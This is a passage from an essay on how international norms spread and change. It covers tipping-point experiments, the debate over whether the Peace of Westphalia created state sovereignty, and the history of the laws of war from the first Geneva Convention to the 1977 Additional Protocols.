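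In five groups the minority was at most 21 per cent, and all five kept the old name, with an average of only 6 per cent of the ordinary participants using the new one by the final round. In the other five groups the minority was between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the ordinary participants in each group changed to the new name. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate was enough to change the outcome.

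Centola and colleagues do not regard 25 per cent as a universal tipping point. In their model, the tipping point depends on how many past encounters people take into account (about twelve in this experiment), and it is lower when memories are short. A wider review, *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025), found average tipping points of 24 per cent in simulations and 27 per cent in empirical studies, with a range from 10 to 43 per cent. Its quantitative analysis covered only cases in which a minority grew into a majority, so it cannot show how often minorities of that size fail to do so.

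There are several reasons to doubt that the figure applies to states. The participants in the experiment had equal power, and any of them could meet any other. They had no reason to prefer one name over another, so they lost nothing by changing once their partners had changed. A state that gives up a weapon or a profitable trade loses something even if every other state does the same, and it may gain by cheating while the others comply. Governments also know roughly how many others have joined, and they can negotiate a joint move instead of waiting to meet one another at random. Finally, the 25 per cent is close to Finnemore and Sikkink's third but measures something different. The 25 per cent were confederates who never gave up, whereas the third consists of states that have adopted a norm and could abandon it.

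A later experiment is a better model of a norm that has become harmful. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) had 1,020 students choose between blue and green over many rounds, nearly always in groups of 20. At first everyone earned more from blue, but preferences gradually shifted until everyone would have earned more from green. Students who failed to match their partner's choice paid a penalty, which was largest for those who changed first.

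In Andreoni and colleagues' model, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the benefit of the better colour and p is the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 40 per cent of the penalty, the threshold is 30 per cent of the group. They predicted that groups would change only when the threshold was below 35 per cent. All six groups with a threshold of 43 per cent stayed with blue, and 11 of the 12 with thresholds of 23 or 30 per cent changed to green. Six more groups set their own penalties, but they set them too high, and five of the six never changed. The prediction was right for 23 of these 24 groups.

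The experimenters also tried to help groups facing the 43 per cent threshold. When students could state their preferred colour in a poll, five of six groups changed. Everyone already knew how preferences were shifting, so the poll probably worked by convincing people that the others were about to move. Rewards for early movers helped three groups in six. Faster information about what others were doing helped only one in six, apparently because would-be leaders quickly saw that nobody was following them. A non-binding vote or declaration, such as those governments have issued on AI, might work like the poll if governments believe that the others mean it. But no laboratory group had a member that could ignore the penalty, as a great power often can.

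### Norms after adoption

Threshold models count adopters, which makes sense only if they have all adopted the same thing. Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, object that the norm life cycle model treats a norm as fixed once it has entered international rules, but governments, courts and campaigners keep arguing about what it means. After Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, its government restricted foreign aid. The French foreign minister proposed delivering aid without the government's consent under the Responsibility to Protect, a doctrine about protecting people from mass atrocities. Most other governments had endorsed the doctrine, as France had, but rejected this reading of it.

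Opponents also remain active throughout. Orchard and Wiener describe "antipreneurs", who defend the existing order against a new norm, as Russia has done by resisting precedents for the Responsibility to Protect. Saboteurs go further and undermine norms that already exist. Wiener nonetheless holds that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm", because people have more reason to accept a rule as legitimate if those it affects can regularly question it.

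These criticisms weaken the third stage, internalisation, more than the second. States can adopt a norm quickly while disagreeing about its details, and vague wording may even speed adoption by letting each government interpret the text in its own way. García Iommi (2019), in *Norm internalisation revisited*, therefore keeps the life cycle but redefines an internalised norm as one that the people concerned accept as valid in law, in social practice and in their own culture. They may still break the norm, and they still argue about how it applies to particular cases. These arguments can help it take root. She also adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or is replaced by another.

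Her test case is the ban on torture, which Ryder McKeown had already used to argue that even internalised norms can die. In his account, the American government both broke the rule after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and campaigned against it. It used some of the same methods as the landmine campaigners, presenting a humanitarian question as one of national security. Charli Carpenter, a political scientist writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, found the idea valuable but the evidence thin. She objected that McKeown relied heavily on the American public's apathy, whereas the strength of an international norm depends on how other states react. She added that a violation may damage the violator's reputation more than the norm. But she accepted that openly claiming a right to do something differs from doing it and denying it. If McKeown is right that the open claim does more harm to a norm,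 a campaign that forces a government to defend its conduct in public could backfire.

Finnemore and Sikkink can answer part of this, since they never claimed that norms always complete the cycle, and they expected new norms to challenge established ones. They have less of an answer to McKeown's complaint that researchers have a "nice norm bias", a preference for studying admirable norms that won. The one-third rule is especially vulnerable to this bias. Women's suffrage and the ban on landmines both spread quickly after a third of states had accepted them, but two successes cannot show how many norms reached a third and stopped. The 1990 UN convention on the rights of migrant workers has about sixty parties after more than three decades, a little under a third of all states. The United States, Canada and every member of the European Union, which together employ many migrant workers, have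 stayed out. The convention could have stalled because it fell short of a third or because these states did not join, and it would take a larger set of failures to tell which condition matters more.

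## Did the Peace of Westphalia create the system of sovereign states?

The Peace of Westphalia is the best-known example of a sudden change in international norms, but since the 1990s a growing number of historians have rejected the traditional account of it. For generations, textbooks taught that diplomats meeting in north-western Germany in the 1640s replaced a Europe under the pope and the emperor with a system of sovereign states, each supreme within its own borders and subject to no other. That account dates the most basic norm of world politics to a single peace settlement. Its critics and defenders disagree about what the treaties meant and whether a change that took centuries can sensibly be given a date.

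### The war and the two treaties

The Thirty Years' War began in 1618 with a revolt in Bohemia against its Habsburg ruler. It grew into a civil war in the Holy Roman Empire, a union of hundreds of mostly German territories under an elected emperor, who was also a Habsburg. The princes, bishops and free cities with seats in the Empire's assembly, the Imperial Diet, fought over religion and how much power the emperor should have. Denmark intervened in 1625, Sweden in 1630 and France in 1635.

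In December 1641 the two sides agreed to hold a peace congress, which they planned to open in July 1643 in two Westphalian towns, Münster and Osnabrück. Nobody had run a congress like it before. The legal historian Heinhard Steiger writes in *Concrete Peace and General Order* that the delegates invented their own procedure and never met in full session. On 24 October 1648 the emperor signed one treaty with France and another with Sweden. The negotiators had hoped for a universal peace but did not get one. LWL, the regional authority for Westphalia, notes in its documentation of an exhibition on the peace that Spain and the Dutch had settled separately that January, while France and Spain fought on.

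Most of the text is about how the Empire should run its own affairs, especially religion. The online collection German History in Documents and Images publishes long extracts in English. The treaties renewed the Religious Peace of 1555, which had recognised Catholic and Lutheran rulers, and extended it to Calvinists. They allowed no other faith anywhere in the Empire. Church property went to whichever side had held it on 1 January 1624. Rulers had to let subjects of another permitted faith worship privately at home, although a separate clause still covered cases where a lord ordered some of them to emigrate. When the Diet split along religious lines, the two sides had to reach an agreement instead of deciding by majority vote.

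Article VIII of the Osnabrück treaty confirmed the princes in their "ancient rights" and in control of their territories. It also gave them a say in the Empire's laws, taxes and wars. They could make alliances with foreign powers for their own security, provided the alliances were not directed against the emperor, the Empire or the peace, and did not conflict with their oaths to the emperor. Another article forbade them to pursue their rights by force. They remained subject to the Empire's laws and courts.

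Sweden and France gained land on different terms. Queen Christina of Sweden received half of Pomerania and other northern territories as fiefs of the Empire, so she held them under the emperor and took a seat in the Diet. France received Metz, Toul, Verdun and the Habsburg rights in Alsace outright. The treaty with France mentions sovereignty in the clauses that transfer this land.

All signatories also agreed to defend every article against anyone who broke it, which made France and Sweden guarantors of the Empire's constitution. According to Steiger, a guarantor had to try a friendly settlement or a legal ruling first, and could use force only if these efforts had failed for three years. The Empire could therefore no longer change its constitution freely. This guarantee is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Peace established the principle of non-intervention.

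### Gross's portal and Philpott's revolution

The source usually cited for the traditional reading is *The Peace of Westphalia, 1648–1948* (1948), an article by the lawyer Leo Gross. Published soon after the United Nations was founded, it opens by comparing the treaties with the UN Charter. Gross called the peace "the majestic portal which leads from the old into the new world". He thought that Europeans had given up the idea of a hierarchy and chosen a system of many states, each sovereign in its territory, equal to the others and free from any outside authority.

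The argument is that the war was partly about whether the emperor and the Catholic Church could impose their authority on Protestant rulers, and they failed. The princes came out of it with a recognised right to make alliances, as independent states do. With no accepted authority above them, rulers then had to regulate their relations by treaty.

Daniel Philpott's *Revolutions in Sovereignty* (2001) makes a stronger argument because it offers a cause and some evidence for it. Philpott argues that Protestant ideas destroyed the legitimacy of the medieval order. In his account, people who came to believe that the Church should have no worldly power fought for the secular princes who could take that power away, and the process culminated in 1648. He describes a second revolution around 1960, when ideas of equality and nationalism ended the colonial empires.

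As evidence, he compares the powers that wanted sovereign states with those that did not. The Wilson Quarterly's *How Ideas Rule the World* summarises this comparison from an article he published in 2000. The German Protestant states and the Dutch wanted independence for themselves. Sweden, which was Lutheran, and France, which had come to tolerate Protestants after a civil war, wanted a system of sovereign states for the rest of Europe. The Catholic German principalities, Spain, Italy and Poland had no interest in one. If growing wealth and armies had been enough to make rulers want such a system, Spain should have been its leading supporter. Spain had 150,000 troops in the 1550s, three times as many as France, and a stream of silver from its colonies, but it was the main opponent of the idea.

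Spain is weaker evidence for Philpott than it looks, because its kings were Habsburgs, like the emperor, and their family benefited if he kept his authority. France was the Habsburgs' main rival and had strong reason to want the emperor's power broken up, whatever the French believed about religion. Poland is a better case for Philpott, since it was Catholic and had no Habsburg king, but it also had less at stake in the Empire.

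Even if Philpott is right about the cause, the "revolution" he describes was large rather than fast. Luther began his protest in 1517, 131 years before the peace, so on this dating the transition lasted about a third as long as the period from 1648 to 2026.

### The case against 1648

*Sovereignty, International Relations, and the Westphalian Myth* (Osiander, 2001) argues that scholars of international relations measure the present against a past that is "largely imaginary". Osiander blames a nineteenth- and twentieth-century fixation on sovereignty.

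The simplest objection is that neither the treaties nor the diplomatic papers around them mention state sovereignty as a principle of international order. The legal historian Randall Lesaffer makes this case in *The non-Westphalian peace* (Oxford University Press, 2014). He traces the confusion to the fact that each treaty was both a peace between the Empire and a foreign crown and a constitutional settlement between the emperor and his princes. The passages that later readers took for statements about sovereignty all belong to the constitutional settlement. He finds the clauses between the Empire and the foreign crowns similar to those of older peace treaties.

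Peter Stirk, in *The Westphalian model and sovereign equality* (2012), reports that the French suggested adding a reference to "all the other rights of sovereignty" to the treaties, but the suggestion was declined. The treaties instead refer to a territorial right (*ius territoriale*), which lawyers understood as a set of separate powers held by a lord. An essay in the LWL collection concludes that the princes gained legal and political standing but did not become sovereign, even as the term was understood at the time.

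The right to make alliances was not new either. Shine (2016), in *Treaties and Turning Points*, notes that princes had been making alliances for at least half a century, and that Brandenburg allied itself with the Netherlands in 1605. The right also did not prove that its holder was sovereign. Stirk notes that the great trading companies could also conclude treaties, wage war and conquer territory. The peace left rulers with less control over their subjects' religion than before.

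The delegates did not behave as though they thought all states were equal. They quarrelled constantly about rank. The Dutch, for example, accepted the hierarchy and wanted to move up it. They demanded the same honours as Venice, but when the French asked whether they aspired to equality with the king of France, they said no. They would also have been insulted to be treated like a vassal of the Empire. According to one historian Stirk quotes, they wanted a place immediately below the emperor and the kings and above the German princes.

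The Holy Roman Empire continued after 1648, and the Library of Congress' *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) credits the treaties with great influence on its constitution until the Empire ended in 1806. The princes still recognised the emperor as their overlord and sent representatives to the Diet. As late as 1773, 125 years after the princes supposedly became sovereign, the jurist Johann Jakob Moser wrote that the imperial court was entitled to stop any German ruler from letting others call him sovereign.

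Critics disagree about when the modern system began. Lesaffer thinks the new European order came after Westphalia and is best represented by the Peace of Utrecht of 1713. Benno Teschke, in *The Myth of 1648* (2003), dates the change even later. He argues that the dynasties ruling in 1648 treated territory as family property, and that modern sovereignty first developed in capitalist England after 1688 and then spread slowly to the continent.

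Stephen Krasner raises a different objection. He argues that states have violated the rules of sovereignty so regularly that the system is "organized hypocrisy". Stirk replies that Krasner still accepts too much of the traditional story. A ruler is a hypocrite only if he accepts the norm he breaks, and for most of the period since 1648, statesmen who treated small states as inferior were following a different norm, which they were willing to defend in public.

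### What the defenders can still claim

One reply is that the treaties recognised sovereignty implicitly. Philpott argues along these lines when he describes the alliance clause as recognition of a crucial prerogative of sovereign states. *The Westphalian myth and the idea of external sovereignty* (2010) accepts that this answers the objection that the treaties lack explicit wording, but finds that it hardly fits what happened afterwards. If the diplomats had tacitly agreed that the princes were sovereign, someone should have acted on that agreement, and a leading German jurist would not have been denying the princes' sovereignty in 1773.

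A more modest defence is that 1648 consolidated a change that was already far advanced. Philpott's wording allows for this, since he describes the Reformation's effects as culminating at Westphalia. Steiger takes a similar position with more legal detail. He agrees that the treaties were neither a basic law for Europe nor the beginning of modern international law, but he calls them the confirming conclusion of a development under way since the fourteenth century, when people first seriously disputed the supremacy of emperor and pope.

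He also finds several new practices. Catholic, Lutheran and Calvinist rulers made peace as parties to the same treaties. They expected the pope to protest, as he did, so they declared in advance that no church law could invalidate the agreement. They also enforced the treaties' guarantee themselves, instead of relying on oaths that the pope could enforce or release. All the monarchs received the title "Majesty", which Steiger sees as legal equality with some differences of protocol. Stirk's evidence about rank suggests that the delegates cared much more about protocol than this implies, but the change in how treaties got their force is real and does not depend on the word "sovereignty".

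Sasson Sofer explicitly rebutted the critics in *The Prominence of Historical Demarcations* (2009). Historians can keep 1648 as a dividing line without claiming that it caused anything. They need some way to split up the past, and even Lesaffer, who calls Westphalia a myth, grants that it is as good a symbol of the mid-seventeenth-century transition as any other event. This seems fair for a chapter heading, but it doesn't show how long the transition took.

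### Dating sovereignty

Finnemore and Sikkink's warning against treating sovereignty as one norm applies here, since its parts have different histories.

| Norm | First proposed | Formal rule | Change in behaviour | Taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kings owe no obedience to emperor or pope | Fourteenth century | No single rule | Sixteenth and seventeenth centuries | Probably by 1713 |
| German princes may ally with foreign powers | Before 1605 | 1648, with limits | By about 1600 | Unclear |
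| All states are equal in law | 1640s for kings, 1750s for all states | 1945 | Uneven since the nineteenth century | After 1945 |

Some of these dates are rough, and a historian of medieval France or Italy might well date the first row earlier. The entry for the 1640s comes from François de Callières, a French diplomat who wrote a popular handbook early in the next century. He wrote that some crowns had tried and failed to introduce a "pretended equality" among kings during the talks at Münster, and that France had kept its ancient pre-eminence.

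The year 1648 appears in only one cell of the table, which records a right that princes already exercised. For sovereignty as a whole, steady change fits better than either of the other two descriptions, because sovereignty developed through a long series of partial steps and the years around 1648 do not account for most of the change. LWL's essays also describe state-building as a process that reached fruition only in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

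The shift toward sovereign states did not proceed at an even pace. When the Empire ended in 1806, under pressure from Napoleon, the remaining German rulers lost their overlord all at once. This quickly changed who answered to whom, but it did not make states equal, since the great powers supervised small states for the next century. A defender of punctuated equilibrium could reasonably look for bursts of change in 1806 or after 1945.

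The narrower settlement inside the Empire, by contrast, did establish a formal rule that can be dated to 1648. The parties built on agreements of 1552 and 1555, extended them to a third faith, fixed 1624 as the reference year and changed how the Diet voted. This fits the pattern of long preparation followed by sudden formal adoption. Steiger credits the arrangement with keeping internal peace for almost a century.

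### How several centuries became one year

Eighteenth-century writers had little need for a founding moment. The Swiss lawyer Emer de Vattel, whose *Law of Nations* (1758) became the standard statement of the equality of states, derived that equality from nature. He argued that people are naturally equal and states are made up of people, so a small republic is as sovereign as a great kingdom, just as a dwarf is as much a man as a giant. Vattel knew that governments did not behave this way. He mentioned the "famous" peace but did not base his principle on it. Stirk observes that doing so would have weakened the argument, because a natural right should not depend on what diplomats happened to agree.

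According to LWL's documentation, German writers and princes of the time admired the settlement because they valued the Empire's constitution as a set of checks and balances that protected them from tyranny. Opinion shifted radically once the Empire was gone, and it became much easier to see the Empire in retrospect as a collection of states that had already been independent in all but name.

In the later nineteenth century, lawyers began to explain legal principles by their history rather than by natural law. If equality between states was a product of European history, it must have begun at some point, and 1648 was an obvious candidate. T. J. Lawrence made the connection in 1885, Frantz Despagnet in 1894 and Lassa Oppenheim in 1905. Stirk finds that such claims were typically about a sentence long and did not quote the treaties. By 1929 the Italian scholar Andrea Rapisardi Mirabelli had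 written a whole study around the idea, and Gross relied heavily on that study.

Some people noticed the error before the Second World War. Edwin Dickinson pointed out in 1920 that the treaties had expressly provided for legal inequalities. An American reviewer of Rapisardi Mirabelli's book complained in 1931 that the error had been repeated too often to be easily corrected. But after the war, when the UN Charter had just made sovereign equality a formal principle, Gross's article traced that principle back three hundred years to the treaties, and for decades almost nobody challenged this account.

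The anniversary probably helped. Governments at Rio negotiated at the same time because of an anniversary, and the 300th anniversary of the Peace of Westphalia in 1948 gave a lawyer a reason to compare it with the new UN Charter. Shine describes the result as stepping stones from 1648 to 1815, 1919 and 1945, which makes the present system look inevitable. The image is also useful to people with little interest in the seventeenth century. Krasner's *Rethinking the Sovereign State Model* calls it simple, arresting and elegant, and notes that it serves as a benchmark for anyone who wants to say that sovereignty is now eroding.

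Reference works then reinforced the date. Clive Parry began his *Consolidated Treaty Series*, a collection of historical treaties, in 1648 because scholars traditionally regarded that year as the foundation of the modern system. Researchers who rely on the collection will find no earlier treaties in it and could easily conclude that there were few that mattered. Lesaffer wants historians to look for the origins of modern treaty-making in the Middle Ages and the sixteenth century instead.

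None of this required anyone to lie, because people more easily remember a treaty with a date and a signature than a slow loss of respect for the emperor. The same thing can happen to any norm that ends up in a well-known document. Anyone who then uses the document to judge how quickly the norm changed will be badly wrong, because a single date makes the change look instantaneous. For Westphalia, the error is somewhere between 130 years and several centuries, depending on which part of sovereignty one means. Citing Westphalia to show that governments could rebuild world order soon after an AI catastrophe would repeat this error.

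The peace does provide some evidence about how quickly enemies can negotiate. The war had lasted 23 years when they agreed to hold a congress. They took nearly seven more years to sign the treaties, even though the continuing war, one of the most destructive in European history, gave them reason to hurry. Foreign armies did not leave until after a further agreement in 1650, and the Diet accepted the treaties as a basic law of the Empire in 1654.

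## Did the laws of war develop in bursts?

The laws of war are a better test than the Peace of Westphalia of how fast norms change. Their main treaties date from 1864, 1899, 1907, 1929, 1949 and 1977, and governments agreed on few general rules in between, so the record looks like a series of bursts. But armies observed limits long before 1864, and much of the change since 1977 has come without a new treaty.

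### Restraint before 1850

Every civilisation has had rules to limit violence in war, as Bugnion notes in *Birth of an idea* (2012), a history of the founding of the Red Cross. Most drew on religion. Soldiers kept them because they believed a god had laid them down, but often ignored them when fighting people of another faith or culture, as the crusaders did. In early modern Europe, jurists such as Hugo Grotius (*On the Law of War and Peace*, 1625) worked out what custom and justice allowed. Kings issued articles of war to their troops, mostly to keep discipline, and opposing commanders made agreements, for example to exchange prisoners.

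Some of these agreements protected the wounded. Before a battle, generals would agree on where the medical posts would stand, and both sides had to respect them. A German doctor named Gurlt later counted 291 treaties protecting field hospitals and medical posts, the last from 1800. The custom lapsed around the time of the French Revolution. Medical services also decayed, which Bugnion blames largely on conscription. A king who had recruited, equipped and paid mercenaries had good reason to keep them alive, but a government that could call up fresh conscripts had less. A wounded French soldier in the 1850s was far less likely to survive than one with the same wound under Napoleon I. By then the old treaties were so obscure that the people about to propose a new one had never heard of them.

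### From Solferino to the first Geneva Convention

On 24 June 1859, French and Piedmontese troops fought the Austrians at Solferino in northern Italy. Of the more than 300,000 men who took part, about 6,000 were killed and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinarians for every 1,000 horses but only one doctor for every 1,000 men. Clearing some 10,000 wounded from the field took six days. Since nothing protected medical staff from enemy fire, armies kept their hospitals far behind the lines, and doctors on the losing side had to abandon their patients or become prisoners.

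Henry Dunant had travelled to Italy to see Napoleon III about a failing business in Algeria. He spent three days nursing the wounded instead, and in November 1862 he published *A Memory of Solferino*. The book ends by proposing that each country form a society of trained volunteers in peacetime, and that governments agree on an international principle to support the societies' work. Dunant printed 1,600 copies and sent many of them to monarchs, ministers and generals. Ferdinando Palasciano, a doctor in Naples, had suggested legal protection before him, arguing in April 1861 that wounded soldiers should be neutral.

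Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a Geneva charity called the Public Welfare Society, read the book and went to see Dunant, but found that he had no plan for carrying out his ideas. In December 1862 the society's executive said the project was beyond it. In January Moynier asked instead for a paper that the society could submit to a welfare congress in Berlin, and it agreed and appointed five men to write it. At their first meeting, on 17 February 1863, the five declared themselves a permanent international committee without anyone's authorisation. The committee became the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

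The idea of a treaty was nearly dropped at this stage. Bugnion infers from the minutes that Dunant was the only committee member pressing for one. When the Berlin congress fell through, the committee called its own conference in Geneva and circulated a draft that did not mention neutrality for medical staff. Without asking his colleagues, Dunant, who was in Berlin for a congress of statisticians, printed a second circular that included it. When he got back, Moynier told him, "We thought you were asking the impossible."

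Thirty-six people attended the conference in October 1863, including delegates from fourteen governments. The British delegate thought that volunteer societies would relieve governments of too much responsibility. The French delegates wanted no civilians on the battlefield and said that mules would be more useful. The organisers still did not intend to discuss neutrality, until a Dutch army doctor, Johan Basting, told them that it was what interested the governments most. The military doctors present knew how many medical staff died in battle to no one's advantage. Kuran's work on hidden preferences helps explain how the committee could have missed support for neutrality that already existed but that nobody had asked about.

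The conference could only make recommendations, so the Swiss government, with French diplomatic support, invited states to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC's *From the battle of Solferino to the eve of the First World War* dates the invitations to 6 June 1864. Delegates from sixteen states met on 8 August. The only real dispute was over volunteer nurses, whom the French delegates had no authority to mention in a treaty. The delegates resolved it by treating volunteers as part of the army medical service without naming them. On 22 August, according to the ICRC, a dozen states adopted the first Geneva Convention. They included Denmark and Prussia, which were still formally at war with each other. The convention made military hospitals and their staff neutral, required armies to care for wounded enemies as well as their own, and adopted the red cross on a white ground as a common sign. It entered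 into force the following June.

The treaty was signed only 21 months after Dunant's book appeared, making it one of the fastest cases on record. It meets the test for sudden change better than Rio or Westphalia, because hardly anyone was campaigning for such a treaty ten years earlier. The rule was also unusually easy to accept. In History News Network's *Crafting the Rules for Hell*, the American legal historian John Fabian Witt calls the sick and wounded "the low-hanging fruit for humanitarians", since no army gains much from harming people who can no longer fight. The Swiss delegates reported that they had no opposing interests to reconcile.

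The founders planned to dissolve their committee once the convention existed, and expected states to keep the convention as a matter of honour. The Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71 proved them wrong. The French and German relief societies were soon at odds, and postal and diplomatic links between the two countries broke down. Both sides then asked the Geneva committee to pass messages, and it acted as a neutral intermediary because nobody else could.

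### The Lieber Code and the 36 years to The Hague

While Dunant was campaigning in Europe, the American government was writing a much more ambitious set of rules. Henry Halleck, the Union army's general-in-chief in the Civil War, asked Francis Lieber, a Prussian-born professor at Columbia College, how to tell lawful enemy soldiers from guerrillas. Halleck liked the reply and had 5,000 copies printed. According to Essential Civil War Curriculum's *The Lieber Code*, the War Department appointed Lieber and four generals in December 1862 to draft a full code. Lieber finished in March, and The American Scholar's *Moral Principle vs. Military Necessity* describes the generals' review as cursory. The government issued the text as General Orders No. 100, dated 24 April 1863. Its 157 articles cover subjects including prisoners, torture, poison and occupied territory.

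Historians disagree about why the government wanted the code. Holquist, in *The Laws of War*, emphasises the snipers, saboteurs and guerrillas whom Union troops faced in occupied territory. Witt puts emancipation first. Americans had maintained since 1775 that no civilised army frees its enemy's slaves, but in late 1862 Lincoln was about to free the Confederacy's slaves and recruit Black soldiers. Confederate leaders announced that they would treat those soldiers as criminals in a slave revolt. By Witt's count, the code has more rules on slavery and Black soldiers than on any other subject. In his review, *Francis Lieber and the Modern Law of War*, Paul Finkelman agrees that slavery was central but finds its influence on the code more complicated than Witt allows. The two explanations are compatible, because guerrillas prompted Halleck's first question and emancipation made a full code urgent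 a few months later.

The code also permitted a great deal of violence. Lieber banned cruelty for its own sake and torture to extract confessions, but he believed short, harsh wars were more humane than long, restrained ones, and allowed most things an army needed to do to win. Just Security's *John Fabian Witt, Lincoln’s Code* objects that this belief has no empirical basis, because nobody can fight the same war again under different rules. American negotiators at The Hague used Lieber's belief to resist humanitarian rules they disliked. Witt sees General Sherman's destructive march through Georgia as a culmination of the laws of war, not a breach of them.

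The whole process took the Union army a few months and other states 36 years. European governments mostly ignored the code, but a few scholars read it. Johann Caspar Bluntschli, a Swiss jurist in Heidelberg, translated it into German in 1866. Fedor Martens, a young Russian lawyer, found it in one of Bluntschli's books and discussed it at length in his 1868 thesis.

In the Franco-Prussian War, French irregulars attacked German troops, who punished whole communities in return. Martens wrote to the Russian war minister in 1872 to propose a conference on the laws of land war. He argued that a code was practical because the Americans had already used one. Russia convened the conference in Brussels in 1874, and Martens and Bluntschli both took part as legal advisers. The delegates agreed on a text, but no state ratified it. Britain was wary from the start, and smaller countries feared that rules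 on occupation would mainly help whoever invaded them.

In 1898, Tsar Nicholas II called a peace conference, mainly to limit armaments. Governments met at The Hague the next year and made little progress on armaments, but they adopted a convention on land warfare that largely followed the Brussels draft. A second conference revised it in 1907. This is a clear case of long preparation followed by sudden formal adoption. As at Rio, no war between the participants determined the date. The Franco-Prussian War had prompted the draft, but a quarter of a century passed before a conference could adopt it.

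### A rule on bombing, made before there were bombers

One of the Brussels rules that reappeared at The Hague prohibited armies from bombarding undefended towns. The rule barely constrained them, since a commander on land had no reason to shell a town he could walk into. In 1907 the delegates extended the rule to attacks from the air. Von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023), in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, point out that no great power yet had a fleet of military aeroplanes, so nobody was giving up a weapon they already valued.

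Governments found ways around the rule as soon as they had aircraft that could bomb cities. During the First World War, both sides described their raids as reprisals, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state commits in response to an enemy's violation. Lawyers then borrowed an exception from the rules of naval war, which let warships shell military targets in undefended ports. Some even argued that the morale of factory workers was itself a military target. Governments could therefore keep affirming that civilians should be spared while ordering air raids on crowded cities. A commission of jurists drafted new rules for air warfare in 1923, but no state ratified them.

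In the Second World War, air forces on both sides bombed cities with little restraint. American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945. After the war, the Allies tried German leaders at Nuremberg for other war crimes but not for bombing civilians. Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the tribunal could have prosecuted German air raids but held back because the Allies had done the same. In their view, this omission did lasting damage, because a rule can lapse when a competent court declines to apply it after massive violations.

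Their own evidence suggests that the rule was weak well before Nuremberg. Lawyers had never agreed on what "undefended" meant, and some thought that the presence of troops was enough to make a town a lawful target. The Hague rules also allowed armies to bombard defended towns and starve besieged ones. So the air war was partly a breach of the law and partly a result of its gaps. Either way, the rule did not stop the conduct it was meant to prevent. Governments could easily agree on it early because the weapon barely existed, and so none had yet learned what they would have to give up to follow it.

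### The four Geneva Conventions of 1949

In 1949, governments adopted the four Geneva Conventions, on the wounded on land, the wounded and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians in enemy hands. Boyd van Dijk, a historian who worked through the drafters' papers for his book *Preparing for War* (2022), thinks the usual explanation, that governments had learned from the Second World War, leaves out too much. In *Ordering the Power to Protect and Destroy Civilian Lives* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2024), he reports that the drafters hardly discussed the Holocaust as such. They also declined to condemn area bombing or starvation blockades, both of which the victors had used.

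Van Dijk attributes the outcome to what states had recently suffered and what they expected to do next. In the 1920s, when its troops were occupying parts of Germany, France had resisted a treaty for civilians in occupied territory. After four years of German occupation, it campaigned for one. But it was also using brutal force in Algeria, Madagascar and Indochina, and it did not want the new rules to apply there. The Soviet Union had refused to join the 1929 convention on prisoners of war, and German lawyers used this to justify starving millions of Soviet prisoners. Stalin boycotted most of the preparations for the new conventions but sent a delegation to the final conference, apparently because he expected a war with the West.

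The most contested question was whether any rules should apply to wars inside a state or an empire. The Red Cross movement had raised the subject in 1912, but according to Giovanni Mantilla's book *Lawmaking under Pressure* (2020), the ICRC hesitated for decades before pressing for a treaty. Britain and France firmly opposed such rules because they had colonies to hold, but they ended up helping to lead the negotiation of Common Article 3. The article appears in all four conventions and sets minimum standards of humane treatment in internal conflicts.

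Mantilla (2018) calls the mechanism behind this reversal *Forum Isolation*. When most delegates want a rule, the few who resist it risk looking inhumane, so they switch to supporting a version that they help to write. Neta Crawford, in Opinio Juris' *Lawmaking Under Pressure Symposium* (2021), credits Mantilla with using social psychology to explain how powerful states become vulnerable when others can outvote them. Granovetter's threshold model treats adoption as a yes or no choice, but here the holdouts also changed the rule being adopted. Common Article 3 left each government free to deny that there was an armed conflict on its territory. Van Dijk finds that the Soviet Union wanted this freedom as much as the colonial powers did.

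The 1949 Geneva Conventions were less sudden than they look, because much of the legal groundwork was done before the Second World War. Between the wars, the ICRC had prepared a draft on enemy civilians, and the Swiss government had planned a conference for 1940 that never met. The war made governments willing to accept binding rules and changed which rules they wanted.

### The Additional Protocols of 1977

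The 1949 conventions protected civilians who had fallen into enemy hands but contained almost no rules on how armies could attack places where civilians lived. In 1956 the ICRC drafted such rules, but governments did not pursue them. Mantilla's *Social Pressure and the Making of Wartime Civilian Protection Rules* quotes a 1965 cable in which the US State Department told its delegates to oppose any resolution that restricted American freedom of action in Vietnam. Britain considered rules on attacks unrealistic.

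Twelve years later, governments adopted two treaties that added to the 1949 conventions. Additional Protocol I, on international conflicts, codified three rules in detail for the first time:

- distinction: attack only combatants and military targets;
- proportionality: do not cause harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the military gain;
- precaution: take feasible steps to avoid civilian casualties.

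Additional Protocol I counted wars against colonial rule, foreign occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts, which gave captured liberation fighters a claim to prisoner-of-war status. Additional Protocol II added protections in civil wars, but only in those that met a high threshold of intensity and organisation.

Decolonisation made this possible by changing who could vote. New African and Asian states, with socialist allies, formed a majority at the conference, which met in four sessions from 1974 to 1977. Atrocities in Algeria and Vietnam had made civilian suffering a prominent issue, and American officials had become more concerned about it themselves. Western governments faced losing one public vote after another. Mantilla found that the Soviet Union, which had at first backed the strictest proposals, then quietly offered to work with the United States on compromises both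 could accept. The resulting rules include phrases like "everything feasible", which leave a lot to the attacker's judgement. Kosirnik (1997), writing from within the ICRC in *The 1977 Protocols*, calls the negotiations arduous but successful.

Scholars still disagree about what the 1977 protocol did. Mantilla argues that it gave civilians their first concrete legal protection from attack. Von Bernstorff and Mensching argue that the distinction between civilians and combatants finally collapsed with it, because it lets an attacker weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, whereas the old rule simply prohibited bombing undefended towns. The old rule was stricter as written, but states broke it in both world wars.

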